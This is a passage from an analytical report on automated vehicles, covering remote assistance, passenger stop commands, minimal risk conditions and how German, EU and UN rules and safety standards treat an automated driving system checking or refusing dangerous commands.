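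Misuse includes a passenger pressing the stop button to block traffic and an assistant approving requests without looking at the picture. Both are easy to foresee, so the manufacturer has to plan for them. Treating a dangerous command as ordinary use is still the safer reading of the standard, because a manufacturer can plausibly call a rare kind of misuse unforeseeable, but not the use of its own stop button.

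### When the advice is wrong

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's practice on remote assistance includes an example in which a vehicle breaks a traffic rule with a remote assistant's permission. As the consortium's director describes it in AutoVision News, construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive. The ADS requests confirmation, the assistant checks the camera and sensor data and approves, and the ADS follows the markings round the obstruction. The practice classifies this help as not safety-critical, and assistants are not responsible for noticing danger and intervening.

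That classification is defensible only if the manoeuvre stays safe when the assistant is wrong. On the shoulder it probably does, because the ADS can detect anything on the ground ahead and stop for it, so the assistant mainly supplies permission rather than information. In the one-way street, the ADS can't detect what is at the far end, and a mistaken "clear" could kill a motorcyclist. If the practice is consistent, an assistant may approve that drive only where the vehicle can check the street for itself.

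The same difficulty arises in the software design. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) explains that in remote assistance, the operator's input replaces the input from the vehicle's perception, while the ADS still produces the output. The perception that keeps the German roadworks truck out of the live lane has to meet level B. A human answer that replaces such perception should need comparable evidence of reliability, but calling the answer advice makes it easy to skip that evidence.

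Koopman argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the important question is whether the operator's decision can harm road users, not whether the operator has a steering wheel. His list of assistants' tasks includes deciding when a vehicle may enter the opposing lane to pass an obstruction. He would treat accepting bad advice as the computer's fault, and would have a computer that can't handle the situation hand over completely to a qualified human driver. These rules would give designers a strong reason to let the ADS reject an approval, but they would also rule out some useful cooperation, since neither the human nor the ADS can see the whole street alone.

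International rules for remote support are only partly finished. ISO/PAS 26361 is meant to classify human remote support functions and set performance requirements for them. *Intelligent transport systems*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists it as an approved work item begun on 20 January 2026, and a United Nations working paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs calls it "upcoming". Because it is unfinished, it gives manufacturers no settled rule on dangerous commands.

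Another standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), came out in June 2025 as ISO 7856 and covers slow level 4 vehicles on predefined routes. Its ISO proof has sections on video and data delay, update rates and the position error that delay causes, all of which matter when an operator sees the motorcyclist where he was five seconds ago. ISO's *Road Vehicles*, a draft numbered TS 17691, adds a model of what remote staff can and can't do, but it too is limited to low speeds, so neither document would help with the motorway stop. The AVSC (2026) published a further practice in August on training and assessing remote assistants.

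### What a safety case has to show

UL 4600, an American standard written specifically for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Koopman and Widen contrast it with ISO 26262, which does not explicitly require adding up the risks from unrelated hazards. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding them up for the whole system. It also counts damage to property and the environment as losses, and provides long lists of points to consider in a safety case.

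UL 4600 covers interaction with people in and around the vehicle. For the wrong-way command, a convincing safety case would need to show how often assistants say "clear" when someone is there, and what the taxi does if the picture is out of date or nobody answers. It would also have to cover cyclists and pedestrians who don't know that an operator is involved. The standard requires companies to monitor safety indicators after deployment. A useful indicator would be the number of times the taxi's sensors detect someone just after an assistant has called the street clear.

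ISO/TS 5083 (2025), an international specification for designing and validating level 3 and level 4 systems, is another basis for such an argument. How much of the control centre the argument should cover depends on what the vehicle needs from its operators. The French ministry's transport directorate, DGITM (2024), states that if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, the safety demonstration must include that intervention. This clearly applies to a taxi that relies on an assistant's view of the far end of the street, but it may not apply to one that uses assistants only to get moving again sooner.

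None of these standards sets a numerical limit on the risk of a single command. The target failure rates in ISO 26262 apply to electronic hardware. ISO 21448 lets the manufacturer choose the acceptance criteria, and UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case define "safe". A fleet company that adopts a limit of 1 in a million per manoeuvre has chosen that limit itself and has to defend it.

### Safer than a human on average

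Many companies defend a broader criterion, which engineers call a positive risk balance. It requires only that an automated vehicle be safer than a human driver on average. This criterion is easy to explain and counts every death equally, whichever hazard caused it.

It also leaves a lot of room for reckless manoeuvres. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million km, a taxi fleet's ordinary driving causes half as many, and each taxi accepts a wrong-way command once every 20,000 km. The fleet would still be safer than human drivers if each wrong-way drive had almost a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, which is 40 times the 2.5 in a million estimated earlier.

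Koopman and Widen object that a good average doesn't excuse such conduct. They imagine a car that rolls through stop signs whenever the junction appears clear. Even if this prevented enough rear-end collisions to reduce total harm, they think people would still consider a machine that breaks the law by design an unreasonable risk. In a similar real case, a manufacturer had to recall a system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h).

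In a more extreme example, Koopman imagines that yearly road deaths in the United States fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child killed on a school crossing by an automated vehicle that was speeding and had run a red light. He calls such patterns risk hot spots and names wrong-way driving as a possible one.

People who defend judging safety by the average reply that 30,000 people are alive who would otherwise have died, and that critics are demanding perfection. Some say that anyone who delays the technology is in effect killing people. Koopman and Widen concede that additional constraints might reduce the net benefit and possibly even net safety.

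The reply is a strong objection to a constraint that would keep the whole fleet off the road, but a much weaker one to a ban on a single optional manoeuvre, because taxis that wait behind the lorry still save nearly all the same lives. The exception is when the lorry is just past the blind bend, because an inflexible ban would then cause deaths itself. Koopman's allowance for justified departures from the rules of the road would cover that case, and it also rebuts the accusation of perfectionism.

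A reader of Koopman's essay raises a different objection, that counting crashes leaves out the value of travel. A strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways would save lives, but the reader doubts that society would or should accept it. This is a fair point about how much risk traffic as a whole should be allowed to create, but it does less to justify the wrong-way drive, where the passenger benefits and the cyclist bears the risk.

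Judging each hazard separately can miss a general increase in risk. Koopman imagines a city in which every automated vehicle drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads could become more dangerous even though there might be no specific defect to recall. Only an overall comparison would reveal this, so average risk is worth keeping as one requirement among several.

But the average takes a long time to measure. Koopman says that no company yet has enough data to draw a credible conclusion about deaths, and a software update can make the earlier record a poor predictor of how the fleet will drive afterwards.

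## When stopping is not the safe choice

Stopping is usually the safe response when an ADS receives a command it should not obey. A taxi that refuses to drive the wrong way up the one-way street stays behind the lorry, which normally causes only a delay. On the motorway, however, the passenger's command is to stop, so the ADS cannot use stopping as its fallback. If it refuses, it has to keep driving with a passenger who has said he wants to get out.

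Refusing the passenger is also more serious than refusing the remote assistant, who is safe in a control centre. The passenger may be afraid of the person beside him, and he can't leave a car doing 110 km/h. But if the car obeys him literally and brakes as hard as it can, the driver one second behind will run into it. The passenger therefore has a strong claim to get out soon but a much weaker one to decide how hard the car brakes, because other people bear most of that risk.

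### What "stop" can mean

The word covers several manoeuvres that endanger different people. The figures below are for a car travelling at 110 km/h.

| What the car does | Usual reason | Time and distance | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes in an emergency, at 8 m/s² | An obstacle ahead | 4 seconds, 58 m | The car behind hits it while it is braking |
| Makes a controlled stop in its lane, at 2 m/s² | A serious fault, or an urgent command | 15 seconds, 233 m | Later traffic hits it while it is standing there |
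| Drives to the next safe place, here a lay-by 2 km ahead | A minor fault, or a command that can wait | 73 seconds, 2 km | The emergency in the car gets worse on the way |
| Deactivates its ADS | Somebody presses a button | Depends on which stop the designers have linked to the button | The person who pressed it expected a different stop |

An obstacle justifies emergency braking because the car would otherwise hit it. Passengers rarely have a comparable reason for commanding a stop. Braking at 8 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² stops the car about 11 seconds sooner, and few emergencies inside a car are so urgent that saving those seconds justifies a probable collision.

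"Deactivation" describes what happens to the software but doesn't specify what the car does. A deactivated car still has to drive itself to a standstill, so its designers have to choose one of the other manoeuvres for it.

### Stopping in the lane or driving to the lay-by

Reaching the lay-by takes about a minute longer than a controlled stop in the lane. Suppose the car is on fire and that minute raises the passenger's chance of dying by 1 in 1,000. In the earlier example, the risk of a fatal collision from standing in a busy lane for ten minutes was about 125 in a million, or 1 in 8,000.

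An unexplained "stop now" meant a real emergency in just under 1% of cases. Even if every such emergency were a fire, driving on to the lay-by would add a risk of only about 10 in a million, so the car should do that. If a smoke detector in the cabin raises the estimated chance of a fire to 90%, driving on adds a risk of 900 in a million and the car should stop in the lane. Stopping in the lane and driving on are equally dangerous when the chance of a fire is 12.5%.

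At night, with 60 vehicles an hour in the lane, only ten would reach the car in ten minutes. If each were as likely to hit it as in the daytime, the risk of standing there would be 5 in a million, and even the unexplained command would be a good enough reason to stop in the lane. If darkness doubles each driver's chance of hitting the car, the two options are about equal. The car may therefore need to respond differently to the same command at noon and at four in the morning.

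The numbers are invented, and the comparison gives risk to the passenger the same weight as risk to anyone else. Someone who gives more weight to the drivers behind, who gain nothing from the stop, would want stronger evidence of a fire before the car stops in front of them.

### The stop button and the call button

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends two emergency functions for passengers, which its executive director, Edward Straub, describes in WardsAuto, a trade publication. The emergency stop commands the vehicle to come to a controlled stop, and the fleet company may restart it afterwards. The emergency call connects the passenger to the company's staff, who can reroute the vehicle or have it pull over somewhere safe.

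Straub compares passenger commands in an automated vehicle to the stop and call buttons in a lift, whose passengers neither control nor supervise it. The comparison describes the passenger's role well but understates the danger, because a lift that stops between floors won't be hit from behind by another lift. Even a "controlled" stop can end in the middle lane of a motorway, since the word describes only how the vehicle stops.

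On a motorway, a call button is better than a stop button because somebody can ask what is wrong before the car does anything hard to undo. A passenger with chest pains, for example, needs to get to a hospital more than he needs the car to stop. But the call works only if somebody answers, and without a stop button a passenger who gets no answer has no other way to end the journey, so it is better to have both.

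The company's power to restart the vehicle also needs a limit. Straub notes that passengers may want to interrupt a trip for reasons unrelated to how well the ADS is driving. One passenger may have pressed the button to get away from another, so the car should not move off again with both inside until someone at the company has spoken to them.

### Deactivation under German law

German law lets an occupant end the journey but leaves the manner of stopping to the vehicle. Under section 1e(2) no. 8 of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, consolidated text, Gesetze im Internet), the technical supervisor or an occupant may deactivate the vehicle at any time, and it then brings itself to the minimal risk condition.

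The clause began as a way of complying with a treaty. The government's bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), gave this power only to the technical supervisor. Its explanatory memorandum cited the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. An ordinary car has a driver who can stop it if necessary, so somebody has to be able to deactivate a driverless one. A United Nations road safety forum accepted in 2018 that this person could be outside the vehicle, at any distance.

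The parliamentary transport committee added the occupants two months later, after discussions with consumer advocates. In its report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), the committee describes the function as an emergency-off switch. It expects the switch to make passengers feel safer, but whether they are safer depends on where the vehicle stops.

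The committee also rewrote the definition of the minimal risk condition. The government's draft required the greatest possible safety only for other road users and third parties, and the committee added the vehicle's occupants. The draft required a standstill at the safest place possible, with hazard lights on, only when the vehicle had a fault or reached the limits of its abilities or its approved area. The committee moved these requirements into the definition, so they now also apply after a passenger presses the button. The definition still mentions only stops initiated by the vehicle or the supervisor. Leaving out stops initiated by occupants was probably an oversight, because no. 8 refers to the same condition for occupants.

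The memorandum contains the best evidence that the button need not cause hard braking. The government expected the vehicle, depending on the traffic and the severity of the fault, to stop at the next possible place rather than brake as in an emergency. This comment explains the definition, not no. 8, and was written before the committee gave occupants the power to deactivate. But no. 8 relies on that definition, so it would be odd to require a harder stop after a passenger's command than after a fault.

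A vehicle can often assess how severe its own faults are, but it cannot determine from a button press how serious the passenger's problem is. Designers could let the first press send the car to the next safe place and a second press stop it sooner. They could also rely on the technical supervisor, who must contact the occupants without delay when the vehicle is put into the minimal risk condition. On a motorway, it would help to start that call while the car is still on its way to the lay-by, which the wording of the act seems to allow.

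The passenger's interests can also conflict with other people's. The definition calls for the greatest possible safety for occupants, other road users and third parties. If the car is on fire, stopping in the lane may be safest for the occupants, while driving on may be safest for everyone else. The act puts the protection of human life first but gives no rule for weighing a passenger's life against the life of the driver behind.

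If a person in a level 3 car brakes hard for no good reason and is hit from behind, that person caused the collision. A passenger in a driverless taxi can make it brake only as hard as its designers have allowed.

### Limits on braking

UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, gives separate braking figures for a fallback and an emergency. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the fallback should slow the car at no more than 4 m/s², except for very short periods or after a severe failure. Braking above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, which is meant for an imminent collision.

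Braking at 4 m/s², the car in the earlier calculation stays at least 17 m ahead of the driver one second behind. A heavy vehicle following at the same speed and distance would still hit it, with a speed difference of about 22 km/h, if it could brake at only 4 m/s². The limit was written for drivers who fail to respond, but it is also a sensible upper limit for a passenger's stop command, since the driver behind faces the same danger in both cases. With a lorry close behind, the car should brake more gently than this.

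UN Regulation 185, the new regulation on automated driving systems, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The responsible UN forum adopted the text in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), although governments can still object to it. According to proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the driving requirements determine when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. In this condition, the vehicle should be stopped with its parking brake on. Examples of stopping places range from its own lane to the nearest parking space.

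On that reading, manufacturers have more freedom than under Regulation 157. The parallel global technical regulation has a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in a table entry on fallback (amendments collected by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), but this does not necessarily limit how hard the vehicle may brake. The rules are also unfinished on the two ways a person could stop a driverless car on a motorway. The working group that drafted them lists deactivation among the provisions to amend or improve, and remote assistance among the subjects still to address.

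### A pull-over that injured a pedestrian

A fallback manoeuvre can hurt someone even at low speed. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 6 m along the road.

In a recall notice filed the following month, Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Leaving the traffic lane would have been a good decision after a minor scrape, but any movement was dangerous with a person under the car, and the software had not detected that she was there.

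Nobody had commanded the manoeuvre, but the case is relevant to stop commands because a passenger or bystander may notice what the sensors have missed. The car dragged her at about 11 km/h. At that speed, an ADS that takes half a second to respond can stop within about 2 m, and a collision from behind is unlikely to be severe. A vehicle creeping to a better place should normally obey "stop" at once, because the reasons for delay at 110 km/h hardly apply and the command may be the only warning it gets.

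### Robotaxis that waited for an answer

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis caused trouble by standing still. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes vehicles that appeared to have stopped in junctions and live lanes, some blocking other robotaxis.

Smith quotes Waymo's explanation that its vehicles treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that Saturday. But so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, which delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

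A small shortage of staff can cause a long delay. Suppose a control centre can answer 40 requests a minute and receives 50. After an hour, 600 vehicles are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. Each waiting vehicle may also block others, which then ask for help too. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make such delays worse.

Before adding Waymo's explanation, Smith had considered two others. The power cut might have disabled the mobile networks, so that the assistants couldn't reach the vehicles. Or the assistants might have reached the vehicles, but the vehicles rejected all their recommendations. Waymo's account supports the backlog explanation but doesn't rule out the other two. The possibility of rejected recommendations matters for any ADS that checks its commands, because a check strict enough to stop a dangerous wrong-way drive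 might also reject the command that would clear a blocked junction.

Each vehicle, judged alone, may have been right to wait. One robotaxi waiting at a dead traffic light is a nuisance, but dozens waiting at once can hold up a fire engine. The risk therefore depends on how many other vehicles in the fleet are also waiting, which the fleet company can see but a single vehicle cannot detect with its sensors. Smith suggests that the company may have to free particular vehicles before others, which is difficult if its software treats every vehicle separately. He and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have also called for emergency plans, drawn up with local officials, that allow for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants.

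### A floor under the minimal risk condition

Smith has urged SAE for four years to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition in its taxonomy. A vehicle that stopped somewhere that fell short of this standard would not count as having reached the condition. He indicates roughly where he would set the standard when he discusses how to classify Waymo's vehicles. If a vehicle waiting for remote help keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, he would call it level 4. If it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

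The label "minimal risk condition" matters because a level 4 vehicle is supposed to cope without anyone taking over. Without a minimum standard for the label, a manufacturer can apply it to any halt, so almost any vehicle that can brake to a halt meets that requirement. Meeting it is then weak evidence that the vehicle is fit to drive without a human. On the motorway, a car that always stops in its lane would have the same status as one that can reach the lay-by.

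The best argument against a floor is that the lane is sometimes the safest place a vehicle can reach. A car whose front sensors have failed should not cross two lanes of traffic to get to the hard shoulder. A rule that accepted only stops outside the traffic lane would encourage pull-overs like Cruise's. The proposed UN guidance takes the same flexible view because the process will vary with the situation and the vehicle's capabilities, and its examples include stopping in the lane. It doesn't directly address Smith's argument. The UN draft has a separate provision against unreasonable disruption of traffic, and a regulator might use that against robotaxis that block a junction, without changing the definition.

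These objections defeat a floor that bans every stop in a live lane, but Smith's comparison with a human driver allows some stops. A human driver might well stop in the lane if the windscreen suddenly went dark, but would not stop there to wait for a phone call. A floor could permit such a stop only when the vehicle has no safer place within reach. The car with failed sensors would then meet the standard, unlike a robotaxi that waited in a junction with working sensors and a clear way out.

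But a manufacturer partly determines which options its cars have. A car with poor backup sensors will have to stop in its lane more often, and each time the manufacturer can truthfully say that the car had no better option. The German requirement to stop in the safest place possible has the same weakness. An effective minimum requirement would therefore also have to cover equipment, for example by requiring a car that uses motorways to be able to leave its lane after any single fault.

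Under the German memorandum, one minimal risk condition can be better than another. In one of its examples, the technical supervisor lets a vehicle drive on slowly to the nearest lay-by so that passengers can get out there rather than on the hard shoulder. The government describes the lay-by as a different minimal risk condition, so "minimal" cannot mean the lowest risk available. Smith nevertheless calls the change from "minimal" to "mitigated" unfortunate. There is a case for his view, because almost any stop mitigates some risk, while the word "minimal" at least gives people a reason to ask whether the vehicle could have stopped somewhere safer.

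The lack of a minimum standard also affects what regulators learn. In its comment on the UN draft, SAE points out that manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach a minimal risk condition when it should have, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place. The draft does not define an unsafe place. This reporting duty also does not cover conflicts with other traffic on the way to the stop. A car that stops in the fast lane after a passenger's command could therefore count as a successful fallback, and the regulator might never hear of it unless another vehicle hits it.

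## Laws that require the vehicle to check a command

German law requires a driverless vehicle to check any manoeuvre that its technical supervisor prescribes and to refuse one that would endanger people (Road Traffic Act, section 1e(2) no. 5, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz). The rule protects people whether or not they are taking part in traffic, so it covers both the cyclist in the one-way street and a child in a front garden. It probably covers passengers too, because the act's definition of the minimal risk condition lists them next to "other" road users, which implies that they are road users themselves.

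The duty to check applies only to manoeuvres from the technical supervisor. A passenger can't prescribe a manoeuvre, only deactivate the vehicle. The implementing ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. The supervisor's assistants need three years' experience in the field and yearly training that ends with simulated disruptions. They also need a licence if they are to release manoeuvres.

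The legal scholars Steven Kleemann and Clemens Arzt wrote in the journal Recht Automobil Wirtschaft in September 2021 that the supervisor is probably either a remote assistant or someone on standby to take over remotely, rather than a remote driver. The wording of the act fits a remote assistant better, because the vehicle has to carry out even a prescribed manoeuvre by itself.

### From the blocked street to the release

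When the taxi comes up behind the broken-down lorry, the ADS must first check whether it can continue legally. If it can, for instance by reversing to the last junction and taking another street, it should do so. If it could continue only by breaking traffic law, no. 3 requires it to put itself into the minimal risk condition. No. 4 then requires it to propose manoeuvres to the supervisor and send her the data she needs to judge them. Here it might propose driving the 40 metres through the side street and send the camera feed.

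Under section 1f(2) no. 1, the supervisor has to assess the proposed manoeuvre and must release it as soon as the vehicle has signalled it, the data are sufficient for her to assess the situation, and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic safety. She therefore can't leave the taxi behind the lorry merely because refusing is more comfortable. If any of these conditions is not met, she has no duty to release the manoeuvre and, on the natural reading, no permission either. For example, when parked vans hide the far end of the street from the camera, the data are insufficient and she has to refuse, without estimating any probabilities.

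The government's bill of March 2021, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, did not include the condition about traffic safety. Read literally, it obliged the supervisor to release a manoeuvre even if the data showed it to be dangerous. The government can hardly have intended this, since it expected her to evaluate each proposal, according to its explanatory memorandum. The final wording removes the doubt by including the condition.

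The ordinance also requires the supervisor, before the taxi moves off, to investigate why it went into the minimal risk condition and whether it needed to, and to record the result. This takes seconds when a lorry is in plain view.

If the ADS has no workable proposal, section 1e(3) lets the supervisor prescribe a manoeuvre herself. This provision relaxes nos. 1 to 4 but not no. 5, so the vehicle still has to check what she prescribes. According to the memorandum, this is expected to happen when the vehicle is already standing safely but cannot determine whether a manoeuvre is permissible. Such a vehicle may still be able to detect a person in its path, so the supervisor can decide whether the manoeuvre is permissible while the vehicle checks for danger.

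How well this division works depends on what the sensors can reach. The first three situations below come from the memorandum.

| Situation | What the supervisor settles | What the vehicle can check |
|---|---|---|
| A traffic light is stuck on red | The light is faulty and the vehicle may cross | Traffic and pedestrians at the junction |
| A crashed vehicle blocks the lane | The vehicle may pass it on the opposing lane | Oncoming traffic, as far as it can see |
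| Passengers would have to get out on a hard shoulder | The vehicle may drive slowly to the next lay-by | The route to the lay-by and traffic nearby |
| A lorry blocks the way and the side street is one-way | The taxi may enter against the sign | Only the part of the side street its sensors reach |

A driver who meets a vehicle coming round a wreck can usually see the wreck and understand what is happening, but a motorcyclist turning into the one-way street has no such warning. The memorandum therefore shows that the legislature wanted supervisors to approve some breaches of traffic rules, but it does not show that the legislature intended to include this one.

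It is also unclear whether a release makes the wrong-way drive legal. According to the memorandum, when a proposal would breach rules in the abstract, the supervisor releases it as permissible "in the concrete situation". On a narrow reading, she only recognises an exception that already exists. Her release would then not legalise a wrong-way drive to save ten minutes, because a human taxi driver has no right to pass a no-entry sign for that reason. A broader reading relies on nos. 3 and 4, which are based on the assumption that the trip can continue only through a breach. Those clauses would have little purpose if a release could never cover a real breach. The narrow reading still seems safer for the one-way street, because the act does not expressly empower the supervisor to suspend a road sign.

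### What "would endanger" means

Endangering people must mean more than causing any increase in risk. Under the memorandum, vehicles are expected to cross the junction with the faulty light and pass the wreck on the opposing lane. Both manoeuvres carry some additional risk, so if any increase counted, the vehicle would have to refuse them as well as the one-way street.

The ordinance supports this conclusion because it qualifies "endanger" in several ways. The federal motor transport authority may approve a vehicle only if its operation does not endanger life or limb, and must withdraw the approval if danger "cannot be ruled out". Nobody can rule out all danger from a moving car, so a literal reading would require the authority to withdraw every approval. Authorities approve an operating area under a less strict test, which requires that the vehicles not *considerably* endanger anyone beyond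 the general risk from ordinary local traffic.

A fleet company might want to apply that last test, which has a clear baseline, to individual commands. The result would depend on the distance over which the company measured the risk. If ordinary traffic causes one death per 100 million km, driving 40 metres carries a risk of 0.0004 in a million. The wrong-way drive, at 2.5 in a million, is over 6,000 times as dangerous. A reliable "clear" reduces its risk to 0.26 in a million, which is still 650 times the ordinary risk. The company should measure the risk over the manoeuvre itself, because averaging it over all the taxi's driving would make it almost disappear.

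The main alternative is to require a concrete danger, meaning that identifiable people would be in actual danger on this occasion. German criminal courts find a concrete danger when only chance prevented an accident. This test comes too late for a vehicle, because the ADS has to decide before the near miss. Under German police law, a concrete danger exists when a situation is sufficiently likely to lead to harm in the foreseeable future, and the worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be. This forward-looking test fits the words "would endanger" best.

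Under this reading, the ADS has to estimate how likely the drive is to put someone in actual danger. In the earlier example, the taxi had a 5% chance of meeting someone if nobody had checked the street, about 3% if the operator said "clear" based on an out-of-date picture, and 0.5% if the picture was current. If one meeting in ten is a near miss, the chance of endangering someone is 0.5%, about 0.3% or 0.05%. A court mindful of how easily a motorcyclist can die might consider even the lowest of these enough. The act sets no threshold, so designers have to choose one without knowing whether a court would accept it.

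The ordinance does contain one number that could help them. A vehicle that must give way, for instance at a junction or pedestrian crossing, has to keep a calculated time to collision of more than three seconds with whoever has priority. A manufacturer may deviate from this only with documented reasons. The ordinance doesn't mention wrong-way driving here, but someone coming legally down a one-way street surely deserves at least as much protection as someone with priority at a junction.

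A three-second margin is 42 metres when the taxi drives at 20 km/h and a motorcyclist approaches at 30 km/h, and 33 metres when the taxi drives at 10 km/h. If a van blocks the view 15 metres ahead, the taxi can't guarantee this margin at either speed. Even with a clear view, the margin gives the taxi and the motorcyclist more time to stop but doesn't keep them from meeting.

### When refusing is more dangerous

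No. 5 has a serious weakness when the lorry stands just past the blind bend. In that example, driving the wrong way carried a risk of 2.5 in a million, and waiting carried a risk of 10 in a million. The only test under the rule is whether the manoeuvre would endanger people. If it would, the vehicle has to go into the minimal risk condition, even though staying in its present position is four times as dangerous as the manoeuvre.

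Other provisions could prevent this result. The act requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm, and the ordinance requires the vehicle to weigh the risks to everyone and everything affected before choosing a manoeuvre. The minimal risk condition must also offer the greatest possible safety. A stop behind a blind bend doesn't meet that requirement if a gateway is free. A court could reasonably read no. 5 together with these provisions and compare the two risks. But the wording doesn't require the court to do so, and a cautious manufacturer will probably program the refusal.

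The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr partly addressed the problem by requiring the immediate removal of a vehicle whose minimal risk condition endangers traffic. The supervisor may then postpone her investigation. But the ordinance's word for the removal, *Abtransport*, suggests a tow truck rather than another automated manoeuvre. If the truck takes half an hour, the 40 cars in the example will already have come round the bend. Someone at the scene could move the taxi sooner, because the ordinance permits manual control from outside the vehicle at walking pace. That person must be within 6 metres, so nobody in a control centre can do this.

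The vehicle can also refuse a command after it has started to carry it out. Under no. 10, it must go into the minimal risk condition if its radio link breaks or somebody gains unauthorised access to the link. If the link fails after 20 metres, stopping on the spot would leave the taxi facing the wrong way between parked vans. The act requires it to stop in the safest possible place, which may well be the far end of the street, 3.6 seconds further on. Designers should therefore work out, before the taxi enters the street, where it would stop if it lost contact.

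Read literally, no. 5 covers only a manoeuvre that the supervisor prescribes, not one that the ADS proposes and she releases. This gap matters less once the manoeuvre has started, because the duty to avoid collisions applies throughout the drive. If a motorcyclist turns in, the taxi has to brake whether the supervisor or the ADS chose the manoeuvre. The gap matters more before the start, when the ADS and the supervisor might each rely on the other's check. The memorandum describes her oversight as a check for what is evident rather than constant monitoring.

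The act at least makes some of these failures traceable. When the supervisor intervenes, the vehicle's keeper must store the commands sent from outside, the times of releases, and the delay and bandwidth of the connection. Investigators could use these records to establish that her picture was five seconds old. The act doesn't list the picture itself or her reasons, so investigators might still be unable to tell whether she overlooked the motorcyclist or could not have seen him.

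The ordinance also requires a company that applies for an operating area to prove that its staff can release manoeuvres and deactivate vehicles there at all times. If the company can no longer ensure this, the authority must revoke the approval. A control centre backlog like the one during the San Francisco power cut would put a German fleet's approval at risk, which gives the company a strong reason to employ enough supervisors.

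### The motorway stop under German law

The release procedure doesn't help a passenger who says "stop now" at 110 km/h, because the memorandum excludes problems that arise and have to be solved at short notice while the vehicle is driving. The vehicle is expected to handle those alone. The passenger can deactivate the vehicle, which then chooses where to stop.

The supervisor might order a stop in the live lane because the passenger on the line reports smoke. If this is a prescribed manoeuvre, the vehicle has to check it. With a car one second behind, braking at 8 m/s² would put that car's driver in concrete danger, so the vehicle must refuse and go into the minimal risk condition instead, which also means stopping, but at the safest place possible. Refusing the command on the motorway therefore changes how and where the car stops, while refusing it in the one-way street leaves the taxi where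 it was.

A careless reading of the ordinance could make the check too lenient. When the vehicle predicts how others will move, it must assume that moving vehicles can brake at no more than 10 m/s². Assuming the full 10 m/s² is cautious for a car in front, which might stop very suddenly, but optimistic for a car behind. In the earlier calculation, a driver who reacted after 1.5 seconds and braked at 6 m/s² hit the front car with a speed difference of 55 km/h. If the ADS assumes that this driver brakes at 10 m/s², it predicts a difference of only 27 km/h. Because the ordinance sets only a maximum, designers can and should assume weaker braking for the vehicle behind.

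The ordinance also forbids a vehicle to rank other people's protection below that of its occupants when it could save the occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of others. This rule concerns unavoidable collisions, not commands. If a designer applied it to a passenger's command to stop a burning car, the passenger's emergency could not automatically outweigh the danger to the traffic behind. The rule does not specify what the vehicle should do when the two risks are equal.

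### European and United Nations rules

European Union law lets an operator confirm a manoeuvre but gives the operator little power to prescribe one. Under the original text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a person outside the vehicle may do what an on-board operator may do, "provided it is safe to do so". That person may confirm a proposed manoeuvre at a standstill, request a slow move after a stop, deactivate the automated driving system, request a stop that minimises risk or change the itinerary. The current consolidated version dates from March 2026.

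The taxi behind the lorry is stationary, so the ADS can propose the 40 metres and the operator can confirm them if that is safe. The definition doesn't specify who must judge whether it is safe. The ADS still performs the whole driving task, including detecting and responding to people, so an operator's confirmation can't excuse it from stopping for the motorcyclist. An operator who draws his own path through the side street would go beyond the list. Calling the path a change of itinerary would not help much, because choosing where the taxi goes doesn't permit it to ignore a sign.

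On the motorway, the operator can request a manoeuvre "aimed at minimising risks in traffic", which describes a controlled stop better than hard braking. An ordinary passenger can do this only if the manufacturer's safety concept gives them the role of on-board operator. The regulation also covers passenger and goods vehicles only in predefined areas or on predefined routes, so the motorway must be part of such an area or route.

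The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. For the one-way street, the result depends on which human driver is chosen for the comparison. A taxi that creeps up the street at 10 km/h with all its sensors working may be safer than a human who does the same, but it is more dangerous than a human who waits behind the lorry, as the law requires. Comparing the taxi with the driver who waits is fairer, since otherwise a manufacturer could justify any offence by pointing to people who commit it more dangerously.

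European approval doesn't determine whether the drive is legal, because the regulation leaves the rules for operating in traffic to the member states. In 2023 the German act still required a German operating permit. The current text in the Bundesministerium der Justiz edition also accepts a European type-approval, but the vehicle must still meet the separate technical requirements, including the check in no. 5.

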